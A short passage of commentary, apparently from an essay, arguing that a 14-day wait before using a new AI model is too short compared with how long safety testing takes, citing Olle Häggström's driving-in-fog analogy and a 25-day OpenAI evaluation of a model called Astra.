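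Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he likens the wait to slowing down to 85 km/h.

Fourteen days is also short compared with how long testing can take. After OpenAI was unable to rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it took 25 days to decide that the model had reached it. If Anthropic's testers took as long, its researchers could spend 11 days using a new model to improve the next one before the results were in.
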